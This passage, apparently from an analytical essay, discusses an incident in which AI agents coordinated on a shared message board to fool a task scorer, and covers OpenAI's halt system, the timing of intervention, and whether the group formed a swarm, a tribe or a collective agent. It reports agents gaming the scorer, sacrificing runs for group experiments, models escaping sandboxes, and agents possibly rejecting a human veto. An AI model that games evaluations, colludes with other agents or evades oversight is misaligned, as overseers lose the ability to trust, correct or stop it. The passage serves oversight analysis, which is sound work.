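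In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out several layers of protection, including sandboxes for models in research and close monitoring of models that staff use. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also stops if the central system fails. The halt doesn't require the agents' consent, so it avoids the problem that agents may accept a stop when alone but not in a group.

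Noticing a problem and deciding to stop the agents now take far longer than stopping them. If responders used the full time allowed for each step, a halt would come about an hour after a monitor flagged the problem. On 11 July, such a halt would have come in time to keep most agents from joining only if a monitor had flagged the first success within about 20 minutes.

OpenAI had further trouble before it announced this system. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, another agent got online from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases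 for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

To halt agents quickly, an operator also has to know which ones to halt. The agents on the board were a small fraction of those that OpenAI had started, and they ran on two different models. Stopping only the known members could have left other members running. Stopping the whole test would have ended many runs that had nothing to do with the attack, but in this case it would have been justified.

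### A swarm, a tribe or a single agent

People disagree about what kind of group the agents formed, and the type of group affects where an overseer should intervene. The events of 11 July best fit a swarm. A discovery spread from agent to agent, most agents joined without being assigned to, and no single agent's departure would obviously have stopped the rest. If the group was a swarm, an overseer should focus on how agents find and influence one another. For example, the overseer could give each agent its own software store, or delay messages long enough to check a new finding before it spreads.

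But unlike bees and simple robots, these agents kept names, specialised, argued and appealed to precedent. Morris calls the group a "tribe", with norms and institutions. The message board supports this description, because its customs could outlast the agents that started them. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages.

On this view, replacing individual members would achieve little if newcomers kept learning the same customs from the board. An overseer would do better to change what newcomers find there, or to establish a human authority whose veto the agents accept. The email case shows that agents sometimes obeyed another agent's veto, but they might not have obeyed one from a person who wanted to end the whole project.

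A third possibility is that the group was itself an agent. The philosopher Christian List holds that a group can be an agent if it has its own beliefs and goals and can act on them. The agents on the board had something like a shared belief, that the scorer would read transcripts, and something like a shared goal, to fool the scorer. They also pursued that goal through experiments that no agent could have done alone, because each experiment ended the run of the agent that carried it out and only the others could use the result.

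These sacrifices are weaker evidence of a group agent than they seem. One agent that agreed to end its run reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another proposed a risky experiment but dropped its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer, because the attempt could have made it fail its task. Both decisions make sense for agents that put their own tasks first and helped others when they had little to lose. Some agents did express loyalty to the collective, but METR's count of reasons for joining suggests loyalty was not the main motive.

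In May 2026, researchers proposed a causal test for collective agency. A group passes if treating it as one agent with one goal correctly predicts how it would respond if circumstances changed. Suppose an overseer had given half the agents on the board an easy way to pass their own tasks. Most of that half would have submitted their answers and left if each agent was pursuing its own score, but if the board was an agent with its own goal, it would have tried to keep them working until everyone could pass.

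Nobody has run such an experiment on these agents. METR could not have, because OpenAI had shut down the main model and METR had no access to it. The transcripts show what the agents did in only one set of circumstances, which is not enough to settle the question.

If the group was an agent, it would look for ways around a blocked channel or a missing member, so an overseer would have to change the group's goal or the beliefs it acted on. The agents returned to OpenAI's software store after Hugging Face locked them out, but this fits all three views equally well, since each remaining agent still had an impossible task of its own.
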